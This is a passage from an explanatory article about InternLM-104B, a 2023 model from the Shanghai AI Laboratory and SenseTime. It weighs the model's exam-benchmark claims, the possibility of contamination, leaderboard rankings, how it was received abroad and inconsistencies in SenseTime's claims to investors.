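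The risk is greatest for the Gaokao questions. Zhong and colleagues collected theirs from public websites, along with the solutions, and GAOKAO-Bench also consists of real past papers. Huang and colleagues avoided national exams for this reason and took most of C-Eval's questions from mock exams, usually in PDF or Word files, which are less likely to end up in training data. They also withheld the answers to the test questions, so developers upload their model's answers to a website that returns a score.

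Hidden answers prevent a developer from downloading the answer key, but its model's training data may still include the original mock exam with its solutions. The questions are public, so a developer could also have people or a stronger model answer them, then train on the results. A developer can also submit repeatedly and keep whichever version scores best, and in November 2025 the C-Eval website accepted up to five submissions a day. There is no evidence that the InternLM team did any of this. Researchers at two of its partner universities, Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong, helped to create GAOKAO-Bench and C-Eval, but that doesn't show that the team had access to hidden answers.

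The scores are mixed evidence of contamination. InternLM-104B led ChatGPT by 14.3 points on GAOKAO-Bench and 11.5 on AGIEval's Gaokao sets, but by 8.3 on C-Eval, where contamination is less likely. Contamination would produce this pattern, but so could the differences in subject between the benchmarks. InternLM-104B also answered 53.9 percent of the SAT English questions correctly without the reading passages, more than GPT-4. But LLaMA-65B got 47.6 percent, so many of the answers can probably be guessed from the wording of the options.

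The mathematics results suggest that InternLM-104B had not memorised past Gaokao papers wholesale. It got none of the 118 fill-in questions right, and its 29.6 on the multiple-choice ones is close to guessing. Its lead on C-Eval also suggests that much of its advantage in Chinese subjects was real.

New exam questions are a cleaner test. When Zhang and colleagues retested six models on the 2023 Gaokao, the two versions of GPT-4 lost 0.6 and 2.4 points, while two small ChatGLM models lost about six each. They consider such drops normal because exams vary in difficulty. *GAOKAO-Eval* (2024) used a stricter version of this test, with only models released before that year's exam and experienced human markers. Even high-scoring models had uneven scores on questions of similar difficulty, whereas human scores matched difficulty more closely.

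The 2023 Gaokao began on the day of the announcement, so new questions were available almost immediately. Outsiders couldn't test InternLM-104B on them because they didn't have the weights, and the developers had not added a 2023 Gaokao result to their GitHub page by November 2024.

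## Reception in China and abroad, and what became of the model

Few people outside China wrote about InternLM-104B in June 2023, and those who did relied on the developers' own scores. By the end of that month, two other Chinese entries had overtaken it on the C-Eval leaderboard, and by the end of August SenseTime had trained a larger replacement.

### Reaction abroad

The Decoder, a German AI news site, seems to have been the only foreign news outlet to report on InternLM-104B that month. It rated the model clearly ahead of ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude on tasks in Chinese, about level with ChatGPT on exams overall, and behind GPT-4. It thought the model gave an interesting view of Chinese research, assuming that the laboratory and SenseTime had "done their best work to date". This caveat was sensible, since SenseTime reported a much stronger model in August.

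Victor Mair, a scholar of Chinese at the University of Pennsylvania, was more enthusiastic. In a post called *InternLM* on the linguistics blog Language Log, he wrote that the news "knocks my socks off" and asked for "independent verification and application by researchers and users outside the project". He also remarked that developments like this one wouldn't help him calm language teachers' fears of AI in the classroom, which was the aim of a talk he was about to give.

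The most critical reading was *InternLM—China's Best (Unverified)*, a post on LessWrong, a forum whose members follow AI closely. The post accepted that the model had reached GPT-3.5's level with similar amounts of data and computing power, and concluded that China's lag behind America in algorithms was shrinking. But its author also had a "gut feeling" that the developers had tuned the model for standardised tests, especially Chinese ones, and noted that the model was consistently bad at mathematics.

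The conclusion about algorithms depends on how much computing power GPT-3.5's training took, which OpenAI had not published. GPT-3's published size and training data imply about 3 × 10²³ operations, roughly a third of InternLM-104B's total, but nobody outside OpenAI knew how much more training went into GPT-3.5. The suspicion about exams is better supported, since most of InternLM-104B's lead on AGIEval came from the Gaokao, though a model trained on a lot of Chinese text would do well on the Gaokao even without special tuning.

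The same author claimed that the team had put significant effort into parallel training "to help evade the US chip ban", but admitted not knowing how impressive this was. The US government had put Nvidia's most powerful AI chips, the A100 and H100, on its export control list in late August 2022. Nvidia then designed the A800 and H800 to fall just below the limit, according to Air Street Press' *The State of AI* (2023), a monthly newsletter.

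One commenter on the post was confused about what the parallel training implied, since the team seemed to have used about 2,000 GPUs and OpenAI had probably used ten times as many for GPT-4. Someone replied that the techniques were completely standard, with only the recovery from failures seeming relatively unusual, and recommended a guide to them by the AI company Hugging Face. Another comment questioned what a basic approach to parallelism had to do with the chip ban. The author withdrew the point, saying they had been "pretty tired" when they wrote the post and were "not sure where that thought came from".

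The commenters were right, since the team would have had to split a model of this size across many GPUs whichever chips it used. Export controls could in principle have affected how it did so. Nvidia had slowed the links between A800s to comply with them, which gives anyone training on A800s a reason to reduce traffic between chips. But the laboratory's language-model clusters contained A100s, which have faster links. The figure of 2,000 GPUs was also a misunderstanding. It was the size of the team's stress test, and the team had not said how many GPUs it used for InternLM-104B.

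### Coverage in China and the C-Eval leaderboard

The day after the announcement, the Chinese news service Yicai published *ChatGPT Outdoes Other Chatbots When Writing Chinese College Entrance Exam Essays* (Lv, 2023), which reported how several chatbots handled essay topics from the Gaokao. ChatGPT did best. ChatGPT and three Chinese chatbots, ERNIE Bot, Spark, and Qihoo 360's Zhinao, all wrote well but needed a few attempts to get the format right. InternLM-104B had no public chatbot that journalists could test in the same way. Such a test would have been useful, because the developers' own score on GAOKAO-Bench covered only multiple-choice questions.

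Chinese criticism of this model is hard to find, but researchers had doubts about Chinese models' exam scores in general. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2024) note in *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models on Discipline Knowledge Acquisition* that some Chinese models came close to GPT-4 on tests of academic subjects, and that earlier research had treated contamination as a possible reason.

The nearest thing to a public contest was C-Eval's leaderboard. When the developers submitted InternLM-104B's answers on 1 June, only GPT-4 had a higher score. By the second half of July, the model was fifth:

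| Model | Developer | Submitted (2023) | C-Eval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM2 | Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI | 25 June | 71.1 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 15 May | 68.7 |
| SenseChat | SenseTime | 20 June | 66.1 |
| AiLMe-100B | APUS | 19 July | 65.2 |
| InternLM-104B | Shanghai AI Laboratory and SenseTime | 1 June | 62.7 |
| ChatGPT (eighth) | OpenAI | 15 May | 54.4 |

SenseTime built the July version of its chatbot SenseChat on InternLM-104B, so SenseChat's June entry may have been the same model with three more weeks of tuning rather than a real rival.

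The leaderboard also includes scores by subject area. InternLM-104B led ChatGPT by 15 points in the social sciences and 14 in the humanities, but by only 5 in science and engineering. It matched GPT-4 in the humanities. The developers' other tests showed the same pattern.

The exact ranking is not very informative. C-Eval's researchers tested OpenAI's models themselves in May, while the Chinese developers above submitted answers later, when the questions had been public for weeks. A small model could also evidently do well on C-Eval while being much weaker than ChatGPT in general. ChatGLM2-6B, which has 6 billion parameters, scored 51.7, less than three points below ChatGPT, but SenseTime's *2023中期业绩简报* (2023), a set of slides for investors, puts it at 46.0 on the English-language MMLU, more than 20 points below ChatGPT's usual score.

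By July, beating ChatGPT on Chinese exams was no longer new either. Air Street Press reported that month that Baidu claimed its new model, ERNIE 3.5, had beaten GPT-3.5 on AGIEval and C-Eval, and had even beaten GPT-4 in Chinese.

### The July upgrade and the downloadable 7B model

The developers presented an upgraded InternLM-104B on 6 July, at the opening of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. Tsinghua University had joined the partners by then. The new version still had 104 billion parameters, but the team had trained it on 1.8 trillion tokens instead of 1.6 trillion, according to Xinmin Weekly, a Shanghai news magazine. It could process about 8,000 tokens at a time, up from 2,000, and handle more than twenty languages. Its score on GSM8K, the test of school mathematics, had risen from 62.9 to 73.2.

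At the speed the team had reported for 1,024 GPUs, training on the extra 200 billion tokens would take about 11 days, so a month was enough time. The higher mathematics score is more likely due to the additional training than to the longer context window, since GSM8K problems already fit in the old one. The new score was still slightly below the 74.9 that Fu and colleagues had reported for ChatGPT.

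Local coverage was favourable but not always accurate. Shine, an English-language news site in Shanghai, reported that the model had beaten ChatGPT in 35 assessments, without saying how many there were in total. It also described the model as "processing contexts at a trillion-parameter scale". This looks like a mistranslation of the Chinese announcement, which called InternLM-104B the first formally released Chinese model in the 千亿 class (around 100 billion parameters) to support an 8,000-token context.

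The developers also released a downloadable model, InternLM-7B, which had 7 billion parameters and came in base and chat versions. Ecosyste.ms dates the creation of its GitHub project to 6 July, the day the conference opened. The *InternLM* model card, the description that accompanies the download, lists a context length of 8,000 tokens, the same as that of the upgraded large model.

InternLM-7B was good for its size. SenseTime's slides for investors list its MMLU score as 52.0, compared with 46.8 for Meta's LLaMA-2-7B and 55.0 for the larger LLaMA-2-13B. InternLM-7B was well ahead of both on C-Eval and AGIEval. Outsiders could now run their own tests. In one of these, LLMEval-2, it came 16th, just behind ChatGLM2-6B and the 33-billion-parameter Vicuna, according to a table that Ecosyste.ms reproduces.

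Both models were called InternLM, and some writers attributed the large model's results to the small one. For example, DataLearner's *InternLM Chat 7B 8K*, an entry in a Chinese database of AI models, describes a free download of about 14.5 gigabytes, which at two bytes per parameter is a model of about 7 billion parameters. But it dates the release to 3 June, before InternLM-7B was public, and repeats the technical report's claims of 1.6 trillion training tokens and better results than ChatGPT's. It also gives the size as 70 billion parameters. SenseTime made a similar mistake in its August press release, which uses "InternLM-70B" in a passage about the 7B model.

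A reader who trusted such an entry would have expected a model that beat ChatGPT and ran on a single GPU. InternLM-7B scored 52.8 and InternLM-104B scored 62.7 on C-Eval, the only exam leaderboard that included both models.

### SenseTime's claims to investors

SenseTime featured InternLM-104B prominently in its half-year results on 28 August. SenseTime's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2023* (2023) calls it the first Chinese base model "to surpass the performance of GPT-3.5-turbo", the model behind the free version of ChatGPT. The investor slides repeat the claim and set a target of having a base model among the world's top three in the second half of the year.

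The company's own table on the next page contradicts this claim. It covers 20 benchmarks, and InternLM-104B is behind ChatGPT on 13 of them. Its average across all 20 is 66.0, against 69.7 for ChatGPT. It scored higher than ChatGPT on C-Eval, on factual questions from NaturalQuestions and on several tests of common sense and sentence completion, but lower on MMLU, AGIEval and nearly all the reading tests.

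Five of the benchmarks allow a direct comparison with the scores from June. (The June figure for ChatGPT on GSM8K is the one from Fu and colleagues.)

| Benchmark | InternLM-104B, June | InternLM-104B, August | ChatGPT, June | ChatGPT, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 67.2 | 64.3 | 67.3 | 69.1 |
| AGIEval | 49.2 | 37.1 | 42.9 | 39.9 |
| C-Eval | 62.7 | 54.4 | 54.4 | 52.5 |
| RACE-high | 88.9 | 79.2 | 81.2 | 80.3 |
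| GSM8K | 62.9 | 52.7 | 74.9 | 78.2 |

ChatGPT's scores moved by at most about three points in either direction, while InternLM-104B's all fell, four of them by 8 to 12 points. SenseTime gives no explanation alongside the table. The August figures can't be for the upgraded version the developers presented in July, because that version scored 73.2 on GSM8K.

In the slides for investors, the 7B model scores 43.7 on AGIEval, well above InternLM-104B's 37.1, and 54.1 on C-Eval, almost the same as the larger model's 54.4. These results are hard to explain if the developers tuned and tested both models in the same way. Most likely, the August scores for InternLM-104B came from the pretrained model, before it learned to follow instructions, and the June scores came from a fine-tuned version. If so, much of the June lead on exams came from fine-tuning, which is consistent with the suspicion on LessWrong.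 This doesn't prove that the team trained on exam questions, since ordinary instruction tuning also raises such scores.

SenseTime has a better case for being first than for surpassing ChatGPT. Its June announcement came before Baidu's similar claim for ERNIE 3.5. But SenseTime's claim was about a base model with "comprehensive capabilities", and that model scored below ChatGPT on most tests in the company's own table.

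The table was mainly meant to introduce a successor, InternLM-123B, which SenseTime had finished training that month. The new model beat ChatGPT on all of the 20 benchmarks except GSM8K, and its average was 80.7, slightly above GPT-4's 80.0. SenseTime ranked it second in the world across a larger set of 51 benchmarks with 300,000 questions. The only outside models in the published table are ChatGPT, GPT-4 and LLaMA-2-70B. It omits Claude 2 and Google's PaLM 2, which were both available by then.

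Ma reported in China Daily that InternLM-123B had exceeded GPT-4 in 12 tests, but did not say how many tests there were. The published table shows it ahead in 12, five of them by less than one point. If those were its only wins among the 51 benchmarks, GPT-4 was level or ahead on the other 39.

Some of the improvements over InternLM-104B are also too large for the extra 19 billion parameters to explain. On C3, a test of Chinese reading comprehension, the score rose from 62.8 to 95.5. Better data and instruction tuning could explain part of the gain, as could training on the benchmark's public practice questions, but SenseTime did not publish enough about the model for anyone to determine the cause.

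The public could register for SenseChat from 31 August, and SenseTime planned to move it to InternLM-123B in September. If it kept to that plan, ordinary users had at most a month with a product built on InternLM-104B.

### The weights and the later models

There is no sign that the developers ever released the weights of InternLM-104B. The InternLM project page on GitHub lists a 20-billion-parameter model in September 2023 and the InternLM2 and InternLM2.5 series in 2024, but no 104B download. *InternLM2-104B*, a web page by the software company Zignuts, advertises an open model of that name as the flagship of the InternLM2 series. No such model appears among the developers' releases, and the writer seems to have combined the size of the 2023 model with the name and open weights of its successors.

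InternLM2, which the laboratory and SenseTime released in January 2024, had at most 20 billion parameters. The laboratory returned to very large models with Intern-S1-Pro, which it open-sourced on 4 February 2026. That model has a trillion parameters in 512 specialised parts, or "experts", but uses only eight experts for each token. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government, this amounts to about 22 billion parameters, roughly a fifth of the number InternLM-104B used.
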